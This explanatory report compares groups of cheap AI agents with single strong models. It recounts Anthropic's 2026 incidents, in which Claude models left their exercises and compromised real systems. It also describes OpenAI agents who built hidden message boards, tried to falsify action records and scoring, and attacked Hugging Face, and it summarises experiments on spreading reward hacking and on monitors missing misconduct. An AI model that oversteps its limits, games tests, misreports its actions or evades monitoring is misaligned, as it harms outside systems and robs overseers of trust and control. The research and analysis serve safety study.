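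In their example, a team of specialists under a coordinator produces a financial report that no member could produce alone. By the same reasoning, a developer could test every agent for a dangerous ability, find nothing, and still have a group with that ability.

A patchwork AGI might also arrive at no clear moment. Its abilities could grow slowly as agents gain skills, or suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinator. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for tasks that groups of agents routinely complete but no single member can. They also propose that, besides making each agent safe, we govern the system as a whole, for instance by keeping agents in a closed market with its own rules and records.

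Patchwork AGI is still a hypothesis. Teams of agents often did no better than a single agent in equal-budget tests, so connecting more agents may not by itself produce general intelligence. But a group doesn't have to be generally intelligent to be dangerous, because one harmful ability may be enough.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which other researchers used two models to write computer code with a security weakness. Claude 3 Opus was capable of the task, but its training led it to refuse harmful requests. A version of Llama 2 with its safeguards disabled was willing but less capable. Individual models succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, while the two together succeeded 43 per cent of the time. People had planned this combination, so the experiment shows that a group can have a new ability, not that it can form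 a new aim.

Hammond and colleagues also consider whether a group could pursue a goal that none of its members has. They imagine moderation bots on a social network that together shift users' political views, though each was built only to increase activity or filter unwanted posts. They call such possibilities speculative, and they knew of no clearly risky case among advanced agents at the time. They were writing well before OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

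There is better evidence for a more ordinary problem. When agents divide a job, they can lose track of the rules that apply to all of it. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared groups with single agents on 12 tasks, using a simulated consultancy and a software team. The groups met business goals better but followed the developer's ethical standards less closely. Agents concentrated on their own pieces and dropped ethical limits that applied to the whole job, and agents that behaved well failed to correct those that didn't.

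Narrow roles have a safety drawback as well as a benefit. An agent that receives less information can leak or misuse less of it, but it is also less able to detect when it is helping to do harm. For example, an agent that drafts payment reminders can't flag an illegal fee if only the planning agent has seen the loan agreement.

### Shared flaws, unread messages and divided blame

Replacing a faulty agent helps if only that agent has the fault. If all the agents run on the same model, the replacement will have the same fault. Hammond and colleagues expect shared faults to be common, because few companies can afford to train the best models and many agents will run on each one.

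Buying models from several companies does not fully solve the problem of shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that two models, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Flaws can also spread from one agent to another. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which a single altered image could spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at every step, for example, the instructions would reach a million agents in about 20 steps, too fast for a company to contain by replacing agents one at a time.

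Copies have one safety advantage. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents running on the same model are less likely to have conflicting goals. Hammond and colleagues think designers could make a group more robust than a single agent, but the evidence on correlated errors suggests the agents would need to fail for different reasons.

A large group also has more opportunities to do harm. By the coverage formula, if 100 independent agents each have a 1 per cent chance of doing harm, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. If the agents share flaws, it is less likely that at least one fails but more likely that many fail together. Replacing one frontier attempt with ten cheap ones is safer only if the expected harm from each cheap attempt is less than about a tenth of that from the frontier attempt.

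Messages in ordinary language are much easier to inspect than the calculations inside a model, but there may be too many to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet during tests. An automatic filter passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. A person spending one minute on each would need about 77 years of full-time work. The transcripts came from many kinds of testing and training, so groups of agents aren't the only source of this problem, but their messages to one another add to it.

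Messages can also become less accurate as agents pass them on. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. The model answered about 96 per cent of factual questions correctly using the original text, but fewer than 60 per cent using the eighth rewrite, a relative loss of roughly 6 per cent per rewrite. An auditor who compared only two consecutive versions might think little was wrong.

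Responsibility for the result can be hard to assign, and Hammond and colleagues identify two legal difficulties. First, if neither the developer nor the user of an agent could reasonably have expected a harm, perhaps neither is liable. This can happen even with a single agent. Second, when several agents are involved, a court may also have to divide responsibility among their owners. Joint and several liability, an existing rule that lets an injured person claim the full amount from any responsible party, could help with the second difficulty but not the first. In the invoice example, one company runs all three agents and is the obvious party to hold responsible, but blame is much harder to assign when the agents belong to different owners.

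### The case for one strong model

A single model is easier to oversee than a group. Its developer can test the same model that customers will use, and an investigator has only one record of actions to follow. If something goes wrong, the company that trained the model is easy to identify and can try to fix the problem. Even Hammond and colleagues, who write about the risks of groups, accept that a single advanced system is comparatively simple to monitor.

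A more capable model may also understand its instructions better, though this doesn't always make it safer. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests whether agents break rules to reach a business target. In 16.2 per cent of cases, the largest Qwen3.6 model behaved safely and a much smaller version did not. The reverse happened in 1.2 per cent. The larger model more often recognised an ethical, legal or safety problem and refused to continue.

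Two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss model showed the opposite pattern. In 12.5 per cent of cases, the 20-billion-parameter version behaved safely and the 120-billion-parameter version did not. The larger model read the code of its tools and found settings it could exploit, while the smaller one ran the tools as they were and accepted the results.

A strong model can do more damage when it misbehaves. *Section 4a*, a summary of the test report for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic as calling the model its best-aligned so far by a significant margin. A model is aligned to the extent that it acts as its developers intend. Anthropic also thought the model likely posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. Both can be true. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does five times as much harm each time, the expected harm is two and a half times as great.

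### Anthropic's incidents of 2026

Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show how much one strong model can do by itself. In each, a Claude model had to break into a practice machine as a security exercise. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and it gained access to real organisations' systems. Each run involved one instance of Claude working alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents and no goal beyond the exercise.

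The company did find two faults in the models' behaviour. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they kept pursuing the task even when it could cause harm. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence that they were real. It published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later reran parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but generally kept going, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

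This had happened even though there was only one model to test. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, its pre-release test report, rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 also had the best result yet on an outside test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. But Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

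Mythos 5 was also hard to supervise. Anthropic concluded that one of its monitoring systems, which uses a Claude model, would probably have missed the incident because the system accepted the claim that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's newer live monitors would have caught it.

Having one model and one developer helped more in the investigation. Anthropic could rerun the model from chosen points, question it about its actions and examine its training, which would be far harder with a group of models from several companies. It found no single root cause but identified a likely contributor. The company had made two versions of Mythos 5, and only one had trained on exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic released the other because employees found it more usable, a choice it now considers a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more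 of this training scored about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

Even with one model, responsibility was shared, because an outside partner had built the exercises. Anthropic believes that cutting the exercises off from the internet as planned would have prevented the incidents. That limit would have worked equally well for a frontier model or a hundred cheap ones. A much weaker agent might have been unable to break into anything, which is a safety advantage, but it would also have been less useful for security testing.

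### Do weaker models behave better?

After the incidents, Anthropic tested eight models in simulations. In a security exercise, the only solution lay outside the permitted area. Other simulations used more ordinary technical jobs that a model couldn't finish without probing or crossing the boundary of its test environment. The Sonnet models are cheaper than the Opus models, and the Mythos models are the most capable.

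| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the security exercise | Runs with an attempt to cross the boundary in technical jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, behaved best in the security exercise, while Mythos 5.1, the most capable of the eight, behaved best in the technical jobs. The gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 was larger than most gaps between cheaper and more expensive models. Anthropic advises caution about the exact order because an AI auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models were also correct when they concluded that they were in a simulation, so the rates may not carry over to real work.

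Broader comparisons don't consistently favour larger or smaller models either. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 (June 2026) reports that the model was less well aligned than recent Opus and Mythos models. But the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (October 2025) reports that Haiku, a small and inexpensive model, compared favourably on many measures with the larger Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5.

The clearest evidence against small models comes from *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents for misbehaviour. Among three sizes of GPT-5.4, the full model misbehaved 12.5 per cent of the time, the mini version 14.3 per cent and the nano version, the smallest, 18.5 per cent. In a variant that gave the models only an opportunity to misbehave, the full model did so 8.9 per cent of the time and nano 20.2 per cent.

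A model's age may affect its safety more than its size does. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models took over from an agent that had begun to misbehave. Haiku 4.5 avoided continuing the bad behaviour about 92 per cent of the time, compared with about 76 per cent for the larger but slightly older Sonnet 4.5 and 58 per cent for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Release date predicted the results better than size, probably because newer models had received better safety training.

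*aiXamine* (2026) also finds that training matters more than size, though very small models may be unable to learn complicated safety rules. Safe behaviour may therefore require its own minimum level of capability. For example, an agent can't follow a rule about private information if it doesn't recognise private information.

Size can also affect how easily someone can make a model behave harmfully. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), researchers trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on harmful trivia data. The full model had the highest harmfulness score, 0.80, followed by nano at 0.73 and mini at 0.60. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports mixed results from earlier work. For example, larger models were more susceptible to corrupted training data, but after training on human feedback they were harder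 for testers to provoke into harmful answers.

More capable models may also misbehave in different ways. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) tested ten model variants and found misbehaviour in more than 65 per cent of cases for eight of them. Some, such as DeepSeek-V3, tended to get around restrictions in several steps, while smaller Qwen models broke them directly. Direct violations are presumably easier to spot, which slightly favours weaker models. But DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, also broke restrictions directly, so size doesn't fully explain the difference.

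A buyer therefore can't assume that a cheaper model is safer or less safe. It makes sense to test the model on the job it will do, and to be wary of saving money by using an old one.

### What averaging can and can't correct

If a cheaper model makes more mistakes, using many copies might seem to be a remedy. Whether it works depends on the kind of mistake. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's errors into bias, which is the error in its average answer, and variance, which is the scatter of its answers around that average:

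error = bias² + variance

If a system averages E independent answers from the same model, the scatter shrinks but the bias stays the same:

error = bias² + variance / E

Suppose the safe temperature limit for a machine is 100 degrees, and a model's answers average 110 with a standard deviation of 20. The average squared error is 10² + 20², or 500. Averaging 16 answers reduces the error to 10² + 20²/16, or 125. Averaging a million answers would still leave the squared error at about 100, because the average would still be about ten degrees too high.

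Hägele and colleagues tested this by collecting 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in a graduate-level science test, then averaging them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size, but bias did not change.

Hägele and colleagues also found that, across science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were, if anything, less consistent, though that trend was noisy. The researchers therefore expect future AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

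If they are right, averaging could remove many of the errors that matter most. But answers are much easier to average than actions. A system can average ten temperature limits, but if one agent deletes the only copy of a file, averaging can't restore it. The system could have several agents vote before every irreversible step, as in the Towers of Hanoi experiment, but this costs more and works only if most of them favour the right step.

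Averaging also can't correct a fault that every copy learned in training. Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives behind their tests matched what people wanted reasonably well, but they worry that where an objective is badly specified, bias will come to dominate as models improve. Anthropic suspects that its models' readiness to cross boundaries comes mainly from reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in how its training tasks are scored. A tendency learned this way is closer to bias than to variance.

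One of Anthropic's four incidents ended when an unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped the attack. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped only about 5.5 per cent of the time, so the original outcome was lucky. If a hundred copies had voted on whether to stop, the attack would almost certainly have continued.

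## What has gone wrong in large groups of agents?

The Claude models that broke into real systems during Anthropic's tests each worked alone, but in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company whose site lets developers share AI models and data. The attack is good evidence of what a large group of agents can do, but it doesn't tell us much about whether contact with other agents made them behave worse. Controlled experiments are better for that, and a researcher at Harvard Business School published 17 of them in November.

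### How the agents found one another

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that each require an agent to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

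Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, because the weakness named in the instructions could not lead to the flag. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of all tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed with one another, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to pass. They all had access to an internal store of software packages, and some noticed traces of other agents there. On 8 July one agent began leaving messages in folder names. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

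OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Agents had been improvising message boards during training since May. In late June the company's responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run that was using such a board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the package store, which erased the old messages, but the agents had a new board two days later.

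### What the agents seemed to want

Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed that the scorer would examine the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They spent days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI's version didn't have.

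The agents tried to replace the target software with an easier version, alter the records of their own actions and tamper with the scoring. They turned to Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. METR had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. By the model's classification, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions. The two motives are hard to separate, since the record of an earlier attempt might reveal both a solution and how the scorer had judged it.

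Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to join and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher and ask for access to data. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

### How they built on one another's work

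The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. While it was active, this successor gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that traced back to it. The agents also developed mailboxes and rules for pausing or vetoing one another's plans, and they adopted digital signatures after one agent accidentally impersonated another.

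The message board allowed some experiments that no agent could have done alone. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it never sees how the scorer works. With the board, it could leave behind a script that would report to the others after it stopped. Leaving the script risked spoiling the agent's own result and brought it no benefit, so coordinators recruited agents that had little budget left, or that had already seen the flag by a forbidden route and expected to fail anyway.

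The agents also advanced the attack on Hugging Face by sharing what they found. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials left exposed on the internet and posted them. Early the next morning it found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and a second agent reproduced the method and posted it for everyone. That afternoon a third agent ran its own commands there. By OpenAI's count, the agents eventually ran commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Of 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part.

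The group was sometimes poorly organised. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment, and the investigators never learned why. By 13 July the agents still had no general way to fool the scorer. METR couldn't tell how much of their coordination had helped and how much had distracted them.

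On 19 July, when the earlier agents were no longer running, agents on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier group had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access to it. Shutting down a group of agents may therefore not be enough if later agents can read what that group wrote.

### What the investigators could establish

METR had the contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. It traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity. There is therefore little doubt about which agents posted the credentials, which used them and in what order, and the attack in this form depended on that sharing.

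It is much harder to tell whether contact made the agents more willing to attack. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. The 1,200 agents on the board were a small, unrepresentative part of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. They might have readily joined an attack wherever they had met.

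Other factors may also have contributed. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, roughly as large as OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company had trained for persistence and collaboration. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. In preliminary tests afterwards, adding the instructions and software from its coding product could cut the tendency to compromise systems during ExploitGym by more than 99 per cent.

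To separate these causes, someone would have to run the same model on the same tasks with and without a message board. METR couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated the model. OpenAI also set the dates the inquiry covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

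The investigators also had to rely heavily on AI to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. One of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. METR didn't catch the model lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

### Planting a cheat

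In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) avoided the selection problem by controlling what each agent saw. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. For example, a test for an addition program might expect 2 + 2 to equal 5. A correct program would fail that test. The instructions told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified and forbade special code for particular test inputs, so a program that returned 5 when given 2 and 2 would be cheating.

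The study covers 17 experiments and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round of the longer experiments. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing the design, sample size and main analysis before collecting the data. The agents ran on six commercial models, and a small additional test used two open ones.

When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent cheated. A further experiment traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be labelled accepted. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68.

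Ninety-four per cent of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. This is the study's most quoted result, but it doesn't measure the record's influence alone. Some problems probably tempt agents to cheat more than others do, and a problem that tempts one agent will tempt its teammates too, so they might have cheated even without seeing the record.

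Vaid therefore planted cheats in the record and varied how many each agent saw.

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Agents did not choose which record they received, so those that saw a cheat were no more inclined to cheat beforehand than those that didn't. The record therefore accounts for the difference between the columns. The Hugging Face incident offers no such comparison. For Luna, seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate by 52 percentage points, a very large effect but well short of the 90-point gap in the live teams.

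Not every model was susceptible. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which the slightly older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the result doesn't show that one company's models are generally safer in groups.

### Rejections, warnings and fresh starts

Rejecting the first cheat may not stop the spread. Vaid tested this by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. When the cheat was recorded as accepted, 96 per cent copied it. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater, 68 per cent still copied it.

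A rejected cheat can still spread because it shows other agents how to pass the faulty test, which no honest program could pass. Even anonymous, unlabeled cheating code raised cheating among single agents from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. The label seems to add to this effect by making the method look permitted.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that then saw those cheats went on to cheat. Vaid takes this as evidence that catching a cheat is not enough, though the audit experiment supports that point better. The reviewer result is weaker evidence than it looks because 33 per cent of agents in the earlier teams had cheated before seeing any cheat, and the main results include no matching group that worked under the reviewer without seeing a cheat.

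Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. After an agent warned the team chat about the faulty test, 20 per cent cheated if the record hadn't labelled the cheat, but 82 per cent did if the record already listed it as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Keeping rejected cheats out of the shared record might also help, though nobody tested that here.

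Agents that object to cheating may also need the power to stop it. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind case study of 100 agents in which a way to pass off fake proofs as real spread through a shared library. About 24 per cent of the agents audited the fakes, warned others or filed complaints, but they had no tools for enforcing the rules. The exploit helped the group clear its last 34 problems in 27 minutes.

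Starting again with a new agent seems to help more. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then moved to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39 per cent of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent if the first had seen an empty record.

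### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far one agent's cheating would spread. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and could see six neighbours' previous code, unlabelled. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work.

On the first of two problems, cheating rose from 11 per cent of agents in the round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Like the 94 per cent, this comparison isn't randomised. Some of what led an agent's neighbours to cheat or not after the first round could also have affected the agent directly.

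Vaid did control whether the honest agents stayed silent or posted warnings. With warnings, cheating reached 12 per cent instead of 30, which is firmer evidence that what neighbours share affects the spread. On the second problem, though, none of the 3,055 submissions involved cheating. Two problems with such different results are too few to predict what would happen in a real company's network.

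Team size alone had almost no effect on cheating. In a separate experiment with empty records, none of the 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and 2 of the 159 in teams of 256 did. Adding agents became dangerous when they could see one another's work, so a hundred isolated attempts at a task carry less of this risk than a hundred agents that share a folder.

### Were these cheap agents?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on strong models, so the incident is little evidence about cheap ones. Most of Vaid's experiments used a cheap model, GPT-5.6 Luna, although Vaid calls all six commercial models in the paper "frontier". Luna ran 16,129 of the 20,111 agents. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5.6 Luna* lists it at $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists the flagship at $4 and $20, about 17 to 20 times as much.

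But cheapness doesn't explain the copying, because accepted cheats increased cheating in every OpenAI model Vaid tested, including Sol. Terra, which costs ten times as much as Luna, copied less often, but that is one comparison within one family of models. The experiments also measured only cheating, not whether a group of Luna agents could do a stronger model's job.

### When the group also does better work

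Shen and colleagues compared AI organisations with single agents running on the same model, measuring both performance and conduct. Ten of the 12 tasks were consultancy briefs based on cases in which US regulators had taken action against companies. One brief was to find ways to raise a regional bank's profits, a problem that a real lender had solved through discriminatory loans.

With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than organisations on a seven-point ethics scale. Some single agents refused the job, and excluding those refusals reduced the gap to 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the proposals also found the organisations' proposals less ethical.

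When an agent working alone refused, there was no proposal, but when one member of an organisation refused, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. The researchers also tried 90 organisations of 3 to 16 agents and found that how they arranged the members made little difference.

With Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, the ethics gap almost disappeared in the consultancy work and in a hospital treatment task, but it stayed the same size in a news recommendation task. The researchers found no consistent gap in the GPT models. GPT-5-mini, a cheaper model, fell below the minimum capability needed to work as an organisation. Organisations running on it were much less effective than single agents because they couldn't follow instructions such as sending emails in the right format.

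The study can't show how a group would behave if it performed only as well as a single agent. The Claude organisations got better business results than single agents did, and in these tasks unethical choices could improve those results. A single agent pushed to perform as well might have made the same unethical choices.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies compared a group of cheap agents with one strong agent that was equally good at the job. Equal performance matters because a system that fails at most of its work may also fail at doing harm, and so look safer than it would be in use.

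To run the comparison, researchers could use tasks with reliable hidden tests and mix in some impossible ones, where the right response is to report the problem. They would adjust the number of cheap agents until the group completed as many of the possible tasks as the strong agent. They could then compare how often each side broke a rule, how serious the violations were and how often each side honestly reported that a task was impossible.

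The cheap agents should do the work twice, once in isolation and once with a shared record, with enough agents each time to match the strong agent's performance. Suppose the strong agent breaks a rule in 20 of 1,000 tasks, the isolated group in 30 and the connected group in 90. Most of the connected group's extra violations would then come from contact, and the buyer could prevent them by restricting what the agents share. If the isolated group instead broke a rule in 80 tasks, restricting contact would prevent few violations, and the buyer would need a better model.

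## Do tests and laws aimed at single models cover groups of cheap ones?

Lawmakers mostly decide which AI models to treat as dangerous by how much computation a company used to train them. A group of cheap agents can therefore fall outside these laws, however capable the group is, unless at least one member runs on a frontier model. Many safety tests have a similar limitation because they examine one model at a time.

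### What the thresholds count

The European Commission explains that the EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that are among the most advanced of their time or have an equivalent impact. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but kept this threshold, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* shows. *EU AI Act*, an online compliance guide, lists the extra duties: developers must evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers.

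California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times as high. That total includes any later training of the same model, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* says large developers must assess catastrophic risks and publish a safety framework and reports on their models. The state's Office of Emergency Services must set up a system for reporting critical incidents, and the Attorney General can seek penalties from companies that don't comply (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

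Neither threshold counts the computation used to run a finished model, and the duties fall on the company that trained it. A business that rents a thousand copies of someone else's model and connects them has trained nothing, so these provisions don't apply to it. The EU's separate rules for sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring, will apply to the whole system, but they depend on its purpose, not on how powerful it is.

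### Computation that no threshold counts

Suppose a company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, which comes to 3.6 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the EU threshold of 10^25. Running the model takes two operations per parameter for each token, or 60 billion operations per token. If 100,000 agents run on this model and each processes 50 tokens a second, day and night, they will together use 10^25 operations in just over a year, none of which count towards the threshold.

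A group's total training computation can also exceed a threshold that none of its models reaches. If five companies each train a different model with 8 × 10^24 operations, the combined total is four times the EU threshold, but the Act's presumption doesn't apply to any of the models, even when one group uses all five.

Regulators shouldn't simply add run-time computation to the total, though, because a group can do a great deal of work with very little computation by the standards of training. The agents that rewrote Prime Intellect's coding tool used about 229 billion tokens. On the 30-billion-parameter model, that would take 1.4 × 10^22 operations, roughly a seven-hundredth of the EU threshold. Run-time computation also allows repeated attempts, which raise coverage but don't give a model an ability it lacks.

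### What a test of one model can miss

A model that fails a dangerous task 100 times in a row may still succeed for someone who makes thousands of attempts. Say an evaluator wants to be 95 per cent confident that a person making N attempts has at most a 5 per cent chance of succeeding. If every trial fails, the number of trials needed is

N × ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58N

where ln is the natural logarithm. To rule out success by somebody with 1,000 attempts, the evaluator would have to watch about 58,000 trials fail. Few could afford that for a task that takes an agent several hours. Scoring each step of the task separately would reveal more from fewer trials, since a model that completes nine steps out of ten may need only more attempts, a tool or a partner to finish. Partners can matter a lot, as the experiment that paired Claude 3 Opus with Llama 2 showed.

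The laws give developers little reason to test groups of models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on how California should carry out SB 53, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to explain how they assess whether "each model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk". A developer could meet that requirement without testing any models together.

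Outside checks are increasing, but they also target developers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor at a developer can ask for tests that give a model tools and run many copies of it, but can't inspect the groups that customers will later build from several companies' models.

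Shen and colleagues tested whole simulated firms and Vaid tested whole networks, but both measured misconduct rather than the most a group could do. Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for abilities that only the group has, which would come closer to measuring that.

### Did small models match Mythos?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. The company gave access only to selected partners, so that defenders could secure the most important systems before similar models became widely available. Outsiders soon asked whether cheap models could already do the same work, in which case restricting one model would achieve much less.

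In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested small and inexpensive models, most of them open, on flaws that Anthropic had publicised. Fort is the founder of AISLE, which runs its own system for finding software flaws with a range of models. He asked each model to assess the piece of code that contained the flaw, and gave it background and sometimes a hint. The models had no tools and couldn't run anything.

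All eight models found the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that had been Anthropic's main example. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters for each token and costs $0.11 per million tokens. By the same rule of thumb as before, a model that size would have to train on more than 460 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold, so a law based on training computation will almost certainly never cover it.

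A subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Only one of the eight models reproduced the full analysis, and another classified the code as safe. The model that did best had failed a much simpler exercise that several others passed. Fort concludes that models' cybersecurity ability is uneven and doesn't rise smoothly with size or price.

After publication, a reader pointed out that one of the small models also reported a flaw in the corrected version of the FreeBSD code. Fort then ran six models three times on each version.

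| Model | Found the flaw in the original code | Raised a false alarm on the corrected code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The models raised false alarms in 12 of 18 runs on the corrected code. In a program with 100,000 pieces of code, 100 of them flawed, models that behaved like this would flag all 100 and about 66,600 sound ones, so only one warning in 667 would be real. False alarms may be rarer on ordinary code, because the corrected version closely resembles the flawed one. But if a model reports a flaw almost every time it is asked, reporting a real one is weak evidence that it can tell flawed code from sound code.

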